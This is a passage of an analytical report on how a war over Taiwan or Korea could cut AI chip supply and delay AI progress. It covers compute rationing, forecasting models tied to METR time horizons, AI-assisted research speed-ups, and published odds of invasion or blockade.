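A stoppage would hit an industry that already cannot get enough chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that electricity for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production replaced it in 2026.

Part of the cause is that manufacturers have been cautious. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though AI spending was soaring. During the pandemic, customers had ordered the same chips from several suppliers, and the manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants. Memory makers had also seen earlier slumps bankrupt most of their rivals.

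CNAS reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million, reportedly because of a lack of CoWoS packaging. TSMC has already put off maintenance to get more out of its full 3-nanometre lines, so it could do little more to make up output lost in a stoppage. The model therefore assumes that a three-month closure delays all later output too.

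AI companies may also find it hard to win capacity from phone makers by offering higher prices, because TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less.

### Who would get the scarce chips

Prices would rise first. Hourly rental prices for accelerators rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, even though faster chips had since come out. Those increases happened while the world's computing power was more than doubling each year.

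Higher production costs would account for only a small part of any rise in accelerator prices after a Korean stoppage. Memory made up 63% of spending on accelerator components in late 2025, so doubling HBM prices would raise component costs by 63%. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its selling price, so it could cover the increase by raising prices about 16%. Buyers short of chips would probably bid prices up much further.

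Owning chips would matter as much as having money, because most buyers could no longer get new ones. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest cloud companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter. It gives about half of its capacity to its cloud business, and could move some of that to Google DeepMind as customers' contracts ended. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hold on to the capacity they rent.

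Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five best-supplied developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Together they used about 6 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks was in operation. The other 62% went to smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. The leading developers could keep growing by taking computing power from these users, but only for a short time. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world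 total triples, which brings them to about 80% within five years. If the world total stopped growing, they would reach 80% in one year at that rate. Few other users would give up that much, so the developers' growth would probably slow sharply within months.

AI developers have already begun to rent computing capacity to each other. In 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. In a crisis, companies with fast-growing revenue would probably win such deals, and academic researchers would be among the first to lose access. CNAS notes that the US government's programme to provide computing to researchers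 received $30 million for 2026, while the largest AI companies planned to invest about $690 billion.

### Customers or research

A developer with a fixed number of accelerators has to decide how many to use for serving users. CNAS lists the main choices as stricter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models and a worse product. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits on weekday mornings in the United States. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's "most intense internal conversations" were about how to divide computing power among its teams.

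Moving computing capacity from customers to research would give a large but one-time gain. If OpenAI stopped serving customers, it would roughly double its research compute, but at the company's past rate of growth, that would replace only about six months of new capacity. OpenAI would also lose the revenue that pays its cloud bills, which it expected to reach about $50 billion in 2026.

Partial shifts are more plausible. A developer could limit free users, charge more for its best model and send simple requests to a smaller one. Epoch AI expects scarcity to have much the same effect even without a war, because demand is growing much faster than serving capacity, which rises 3.4-fold a year. It adds that ordinary users might not get worse AI, since small models are improving fast enough to match today's best ones soon.

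AI research increasingly competes with paying customers for accelerators, because researchers' coding agents run on chips that could otherwise serve those customers. OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Rationing by governments

Governments might intervene in these choices. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to fill orders for national defence before other orders. In a war over Taiwan, the armed forces would probably claim part of the remaining fabs' output, and might also claim computing time in AI data centres.

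AI developers would not necessarily get the next share of chip production. In 2021, car makers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished for lack of chips worth a few dollars each, and the shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion in sales. A government facing factory closures might send the remaining logic capacity to makers of cars, medical equipment and telephone networks. AI companies could still outbid those buyers for accelerators, which have few other uses, but not for the wafers needed to make more.

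Export rules are another form of rationing. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China, even an older model, is one fewer for the United States and its allies, because old and new accelerators need the same wafers, memory and packaging. In March 2026, when uncertainty over US rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to the newer Rubin chips that American companies had ordered. US rules require H200 exporters to certify that their sales do not reduce American supply, and CNAS doubts that any company could do so credibly while supply is this tight. A stoppage in Taiwan or South Korea would strengthen CNAS's argument.

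### The United States and China

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that losing Taiwan would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI because China is funding its own chip production. America's narrow lead in AI models depends largely on its access to better chips from Taiwan, according to Lawfare.

The opposing argument is that the United States could keep its lead because it already owns far more accelerators and China would lose foreign supplies too. China still buys and smuggles chips from abroad. In 2024 and 2025 it recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. China could not easily make up the loss by restarting captured TSMC fabs, and Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military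 restraint, agrees.

If the United States holds 72% of the 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and China holds 10%, as customs records suggest, the United States will have about 38 million and China 5.3 million, a lead of about seven to one. The Chinese figure is probably too high, since the lower estimate of China's share is 6%.

Suppose the United States then receives no new accelerators, while China makes 1 million H100e in 2027 and doubles its output every year. The ratio falls to about 4.5 to one by the end of 2028, and China overtakes the United States during 2031, the fifth year. Chinese output would probably grow more slowly than that at first because Huawei would lack foreign HBM.

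Replacing Taiwan's packaging capacity would probably take three to five years, so the United States would have new chips again before or around the time China caught up. China would gain ground every year that Taiwan stayed closed, but it would start so far behind that the United States would still be well ahead after a closure of one or two years.

A Korean war would favour the United States more clearly. Micron could still supply enough memory for up to 15 million H100e of new accelerators in 2027, nearly three times China's total stock, and most of them would go to American companies.

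Total chip capacity is a common measure, but it makes China's position look stronger than this because most Chinese plants make older chips that are of no use for accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports an analyst's argument that China, with 12% of the world's capacity, would hold about a third if Taiwan (22%) and South Korea (28%) both dropped out. On those figures, China's share would be 24% (12 of the remaining 50 points).

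National totals may matter less than how much computing power one developer can gather. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the decisive question was whether China could concentrate enough of them for one laboratory to match its American rivals. China's data centres are still far from that scale. According to Epoch AI, a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

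A long stoppage could make it easier for China to catch up by concentrating its chips. While American developers are adding accelerators quickly, a Chinese laboratory has to keep adding its own just to stay the same distance behind. If American growth stopped, the Chinese government could pool chips from several companies to try to match a level of computing power that was no longer rising. Even then, it would need to link accelerators in many data centres, and the companies that gave them up would lose the capacity to serve their own users.

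## How a loss of compute delays AI progress

A chip shortage would probably delay AI progress by less time than the shortage lasted, but published models differ on how much less. If a war held the growth of compute (computing power) to a third of its normal rate for two years, a model that ties progress to the growth of compute gives a delay of about 16 months. One that ties progress to the amount of compute gives about 7 months. AI that does more of the research could shorten the delay, and an economic collapse could lengthen it.

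### How forecasters measure progress

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit, runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

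A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes its tasks several times faster than a person would. The horizon does not mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark.

METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Long horizons are hard to measure. The January 2026 version of the tests had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five.

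### If progress follows the growth of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the fact that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate, between 2018 and 2025. Its model explains how growth in compute could cause growth in time horizons.

They first assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiplied together:

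Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If better methods double A, a training run achieves what used to take twice as much compute. F can be any smooth function.

They then use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

increase in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run:

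growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Horizons grow because of both training compute and algorithms:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments both grow in step with total research compute, the equations combine into:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

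Horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so the whole multiplier is about 0.89. With that multiplier, ten times as much research compute would make the horizon nearly eight times as long.

This version leaves out human researchers because it treats experiments as the main limit on new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version that includes researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth entirely would leave about a tenth of the usual horizon growth, provided the company kept hiring.

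### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that differ only in training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

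The fit used one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope had an R² of 0.906, meaning it explained about 91% of the variation those starting levels left over. Part of the mismatch arose because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

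The line still flattened slightly at the top, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted a little better, with an R² of 0.972. If returns diminish, each step takes more compute than the last, and a slowdown in compute delays progress more.

The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families of models. It also supports only part of the theory, because all the models in a family share the same algorithms, so the test cannot show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. That link accounts for nearly half of all horizon growth in the theoretical model.

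### The projection for OpenAI

To forecast horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed the slower rate would continue after 2030.

On that path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. Distant milestones are delayed more because developers reach the nearer ones while compute is still growing fast. With diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

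The projection's dates are already obsolete. In May 2026 METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models were approaching or passing. A working month of about 167 hours is about ten times that, or about a year's progress at tenfold growth a year. The projection also describes a permanent slowdown, so its delays keep growing. After a war, the delay would stop growing once chip supply returned to its normal growth rate.

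### A two-year slowdown

Suppose that horizons normally double every 3.6 months and that a war cuts the growth rate of research compute to a third for two years. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, it now grows only 1.6-fold, because 1.6 multiplied by itself three times is about four. The growth model then gives:

- normal progress: 24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings
- progress in the slowdown: 24 ÷ 10.8 = 2.2 doublings
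- shortfall: 4.4 doublings, or 4.4 × 3.6 = 16 months

A model family that started with an eight-hour horizon would reach about 37 hours instead of about 810. The general formula is:

delay = length of the slowdown × (1 − share of normal growth that remains)

The length of the delay does not depend on how fast horizons double. If they doubled every seven months, the delay would still be 16 months, but the final horizon would be about five times shorter than expected instead of 22 times. The delay would remain after compute growth returned to normal. Developers could make it up only if compute then grew faster than normal, which would require chip plants to replace their lost output.

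The 16-month estimate also assumes that a slowdown in compute growth affects algorithmic progress immediately. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would keep finding improvements, though each would be harder to find than the last. If λ is 1 and compute normally grows fourfold a year, researchers would still make about half of the usual algorithmic gains during two years without any compute growth. By the end of that period, AI progress would be about 18 months behind, compared with 24 months under the long-run formula.

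The largest doubt is about the constant that links horizon growth to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues fitted it to data up to 2025, most of it from a period of slower progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

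The 16-month estimate stands if each increase in compute now brings more progress than it used to, but the delay would be shorter if the extra speed comes from something that does not need more compute.

### If progress follows the amount of compute

An economist at Texas A&M University treats progress as something that continues at whatever speed the existing chips allow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between two milestones. It begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The central equation is:

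research speed = productivity × √(research share × compute)

Productivity rises tenfold over the period as the AI models that help with the research become more capable. Speed grows with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. With half of all compute going to research, the whole period takes 18 months.

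The time needed with a different research share comes from this formula, where T is in months:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ research share) × (2^1.5 − 1)

If a developer halves its research share to 25%, T rises to 22.1 months. Halving the share therefore adds only about four months, partly because the developer's total compute keeps growing in the meantime.

If a chip shortage froze compute at the start of the period, the same amount of research would take about 32 months instead of 18. If compute resumed its normal growth after two years, the research would take about 30 months, a delay of 12. Progress would continue because better AI models would keep raising productivity, but it would fall further behind the trend. After a year without growth, a developer would have a quarter of the compute it had expected and would work at half the expected speed for any given level of AI.

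The table compares the two models on the cases in the worked estimate of chip supply, assuming that each disruption slows the leading developers' research compute as much as it slows the world total over two years. For the level-based model, the disruption is also assumed to begin at the start of Gan's 18-month period.

| Case | Share of normal compute growth left | Delay if progress follows growth | Delay if progress follows amount |
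|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month stoppage | 87% | 3 months | 1 month |
| Loss of Korean HBM | 34% | 16 months | 7 months |
| Loss of Taiwanese output | 9% | 22 months | 11 months |
| Loss of both | 1% | 24 months | 12 months |

Gan describes the numbers behind the model as illustrative. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives a delay of 12 months from a two-year freeze. The delay would be about 20 months if speed rose in direct proportion to compute, and about 6 months if it rose with the fourth root.

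A slowdown at the leading developers would also slow the developers that learn from them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. In a Taiwan crisis, Chinese developers might therefore gain on American ones more slowly than a comparison of new chip supplies suggests.

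### AI that does AI research

Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI could speed up its own development without more compute. Evidence from 2026 makes that exclusion harder to defend. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up measured from benchmark scores was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

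If the rate of progress has doubled and AI use explains 80% of the increase, AI use accounts for 40% of current progress. Suppose this part continued unchanged in a chip shortage while the other 60% slowed to a third of its normal rate. Total progress would fall to 60% of normal, and a two-year slowdown would delay progress by about 10 months, compared with 16 if all progress slowed to a third.

AI research assistants also need chips, so their contribution might fall in a shortage. METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, according to its conclusions quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so the finding is weak evidence about a company that could not buy more. METR also had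 little confidence in the finding. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also notes.

Speeding up researchers does not speed up AI progress by the same amount. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic has suggested that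 doubling the pace would take much more, roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed. One likely reason progress speeds up less is that experiments need compute no matter how quickly researchers write code.

The most direct study of progress with a fixed stock of chips is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It asks when AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Two things have to improve fast enough:

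- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.
- **Efficiency** is the research output that AI gets from each unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up.

For both capability and efficiency, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of times the quantity doubles when total research effort doubles. For capability, the quantity is the most research that the remaining human tasks would allow. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. At 1.07, doubling the research effort makes each chip about 2.1 times as productive, just enough for the next doubling of effort. At 0.45, each chip becomes only about 1.4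 times as productive, and progress slows.

Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest, and existing estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten. The 49% is probably too high for a real chip shortage, because the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Still, it is high enough that a forecaster should not assume a chip shortage would stop AI progress.

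### Taking chips from customers

Developers could also protect research by serving fewer customers. The reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) allocates 50% of a developer's compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Moving the entire customer share to capability research would increase the compute for that research 1.9-fold. In Gan's model, a two-year freeze would then cause a delay of about 5 months instead of 12. Moving half of the customer share would cut the delay to about 8 months.

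The growth model gives less benefit. If research compute normally grows fourfold a year, a 1.9-fold increase is worth under six months.

Developers can also shift research compute to training. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that giving training a larger share would let them keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024. Raising that share to half would increase training compute fivefold and, on the growth model's figures, roughly double the time horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals less than four months of progress. The shift would also cut the compute available for experiments by more than two-fifths, which would slow algorithmic progress later.

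### Lead times

Compute growth may slow even without a war. Epoch AI bases this argument on lead times, the time between planning a project and using the result. Lead times get longer as projects get bigger:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting accelerators | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying accelerators | About 6 months |
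| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, because the returns are uncertain. Epoch AI expects them to pay for one stage, see what its products earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times make each stage slower, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times move that date to about 2035.

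The slowdown had not begun by 2026. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025 and expected cloud bills of about $50 billion for 2026, much faster growth than Epoch AI's example assumed. Epoch AI also accepts that lead times can shrink. Colossus, xAI's data centre, was finished in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes up to two years. The extra delay per tenfold increase could be as short as four months.

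If lead times do slow growth, a war would prevent fewer doublings of the time horizon, because AI would have been improving more slowly. But the delay in months would be the same. In the growth model, a two-year halt in compute growth delays progress by 24 months at any normal rate of growth. Recovery could take longer, since replacing destroyed fabs is the slowest item in the table and investors would have to commit money before they saw any return.

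### Wartime spending and economic collapse

A war would also give governments a reason to spend much more on AI. Epoch AI says an "AI Manhattan Project", a very large government programme, could shorten lead times. During a stoppage, though, extra money could only speed up the construction of new plants, because no existing plant could finish the accelerators.

A government could pool existing chips much sooner. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. If a single project could use all of it as efficiently as OpenAI used its own share, the gain in the growth model would equal about eight months of normal compute growth. In Gan's model, research would run about 1.6 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller if the companies kept serving customers or the armed forces used some of the chips for other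 work.

Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to shrink the US economy by 6.6% in its first year, which could reduce the investment and sales that AI developers depend on. While chips were unavailable, a lack of money would do little more to slow compute growth, but it could force developers to cut staff. Whitfill and colleagues point out that compute and hiring depend on much the same investment. If both slowed together, staff growth would no longer make up for a small part of the lost compute, and progress would fall in full proportion to compute.

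The financial damage would matter most after the plants reopened, when developers would need money for new chips. If weak investment held compute growth at a third of its normal rate for one more year, the growth model's estimate of the delay would rise from 16 months to 24.

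## How likely a disruption is, and how AI forecasts count it

Most forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan imply a risk of roughly 3% to 10% a year. If the risk were 3% a year and a war delayed AI by three years, the risk would add about five months to the average forecast for a milestone five years away. Most AI forecasts leave this risk out, and some that mention a war assume AI would cause it.

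### The odds of an invasion

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. In July 2025, the combined forecast on its question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) was a 20% chance of an invasion before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. An invasion counts only if China sends at least 1,000 troops to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. A missile campaign or a blockade would not count, though either could stop chip output.

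The forecast for 2028 fell to 15% that autumn and to 10% by November 2025, when 886 people had answered the question. A forecast for a fixed date should fall as the date approaches, because less time remains for the event to happen. But at a constant yearly risk, July's 20% would have fallen only to about 17.5% by November, so most of the fall was a change of opinion.

Betting sites gave higher odds for the same deadline. In June 2026, Polymarket, where people bet real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 15.5%, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). A month earlier, it put the chance of an invasion during 2026 at 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). Manifold, where people bet mostly for play money, gave 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030,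 according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author had bet that the 22% was too high.

A market price can overstate a small risk because betting against it ties up money until the contract ends. In June, the "no" side of Polymarket's 2027 invasion contract cost 84.5 cents and would pay a dollar 18 months later if there was no invasion. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere and Polymarket paid no interest, buying "no" made sense only if they thought the risk was below about 10%, and buying "yes" only if they thought it was above about 16%. The price of 15.5% is therefore compatible with any estimate in between. Trading was also thin, at about $916,000 in total, compared with nearly $54 million on whether the US government would confirm that aliens exist.

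Forecasts for different periods are easier to compare as yearly risks. If P is the chance of an event within n years and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

*Formosa*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by McGuire and Ottinger, cites about 800 forecasters who put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan within ten years at 37%, or 4.5% a year. McGuire, who did the analysis and has a strong record forecasting the war in Ukraine, thinks 25%, or 2.8% a year, is more realistic.

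### Blockades, quarantines and small islands

Metaculus forecasters think a blockade of Taiwan is more likely than an invasion. In March 2025, their forecast on *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) was 40% by 2030 and 60% by 2035. By November, the 2035 forecast had risen to 70%, but only 90 people had answered the question, a tenth as many as had answered the one about an invasion.

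In June 2026, the research firm Continuum Economics put the chance of an invasion or full blockade of Taiwan in 2027 at 10%. In August, citing China's coast guard patrols, it raised its estimate for a full quarantine in 2027–28 from 10–15% to 20% (*Taiwan: China Coastguard Quarantine Risks Grow*). It also put the chance that China would take some further measures, beyond radioing ships for information, above 50%.

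The table shows how the answer changes with the event and the period.

| Event | Source and date | Period | Chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | McGuire | Ten years | 25% | 3% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, November 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, July 2025 | Before 2035 | 41% | 5% |
| Invasion | Polymarket, June 2026 | Before 2028 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Invasion or full blockade | Continuum Economics, June 2026 | 2027 | 10% | 10% |
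| Full quarantine | Continuum Economics, August 2026 | 2027–28 | 20% | 11% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus, November 2025 | Before 2035 | 70% | 12% |

The rules for resolving a forecast question matter as much as its headline. One betting contract on a blockade in 2026 excludes cases where shipowners reroute their vessels voluntarily, without Chinese enforcement. Such rerouting could cause Taiwan to run out of gas and still not count as a blockade under the contract.

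Forecasts about Taiwan's outlying islands are even less informative about chip supply. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of* (2026) concerns an unauthorised Chinese military landing on Pratas, and the forecast stood at 23% in March 2026. The question counts only a public accusation, so a landing that Taiwan kept quiet about would not count. A landing on Pratas also would not directly stop a fab.

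### What officials and experts expect

US officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from October. They have long believed that Xi told his military to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, but that is a deadline for being ready rather than a planned attack date. His anti-corruption campaign has since slowed the preparations and reduced the military commission from seven members to two active ones, including Xi.

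The officials also think China wants to see whether Taiwan elects a friendlier government in January 2028. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, and especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected, they expect China to consider force more seriously, which one official suggested would make 2028 tense.

Hobepappel (2026), writing for an Estonian defence think tank, is less worried. He thinks war is unlikely in 2027 and 2028, and perhaps in 2029, because the purges have weakened China's ability to attack and Taiwan's domestic politics have made an attack less urgent. Both assessments concern an attack on Taiwan, so they are weaker evidence about a quarantine, which depends more on coast guard ships than on a reformed army.

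Expert survey results also depend on wording. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. Many experts thought China was likely to use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, though not necessarily to invade. Forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. These findings are compatible because "some kind of force" can include seizing a small island.

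### Korea

Published odds of a Korean war are much scarcer. Bloomberg's study gave no number, and Wi Sung-lac's 30% was for a skirmish.

The Koreas have gone 73 years without a major war since the 1953 armistice, which allows a rough estimate of the risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have not yet happened, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years. This gives 1 ÷ 75, or about 1.3% a year. The rule leaves out everything known about the two countries, including North Korea's nuclear weapons, its new ties with Russia and Kim's fear of losing. It also gives 1.3% a year for Taiwan, counting from 1949. That is less than half of McGuire's estimate, because forecasters give weight to China's military build-up.

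### Adding the risk to an AI forecast

The simplest way to include war in a forecast is to multiply two numbers:

average delay = chance that war starts before the milestone × length of the delay

Suppose AI would reach some milestone in exactly five years without a war, and the risk of war is 3% a year. The chance of a war within five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. If a war would delay the milestone by three years, the average delay is 14% of 36 months, or about five months.

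In this example, the milestone has an 86% chance of arriving on time and a 14% chance of arriving three years late. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is therefore still the on-time date. A forecaster who gives only the median would report the same date with or without the risk of war.

Real forecasts are spread over many years, so a risk of war does move their median. If, without a war, the milestone were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, the median would also be five years. The same risk of war would move the average by about five months and the median by about four. Both shifts are small compared with a ten-year range.

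The average delay grows quickly as the risk or the damage increases. The table shows this delay in months for a milestone five years away.

| Yearly risk | Chance within five years | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 5% | 23% | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 5 | 15 | 25 |

A three-year delay is a severe case, since even a two-year loss of Taiwanese output delays progress by about 11 to 22 months in the models described earlier. The 10% row would be too pessimistic for most forecasters, because such figures include many blockades and quarantines that would be short or would let chips through. The right input is the chance of a crisis that stops chip production for a long time, and none of the platforms has a question directly about that.

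If a Korean war had a 1.3% yearly chance, independent of the 3% for Taiwan, the chance of at least one war in five years would rise from 14% to about 20%. If either war caused a three-year delay, the average delay would grow from five months to seven.

The formula also treats a war in the last month before a milestone and one in the first month as equally damaging. A late war would usually cause less delay, because developers would need little additional computing power to finish. Suppose a war cut progress to a third of its normal speed for two years, which would cause a 16-month delay if the milestone were still far off. If the war started when the milestone was three months away, the remaining work would take nine months, so the delay would be only six months.

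### How AI forecasts treat war

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has far more computing power. The LessWrong post describes a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. In both, the conflict results from the AI race, so neither covers a war over Taiwan's political status that happens to destroy the chip supply.

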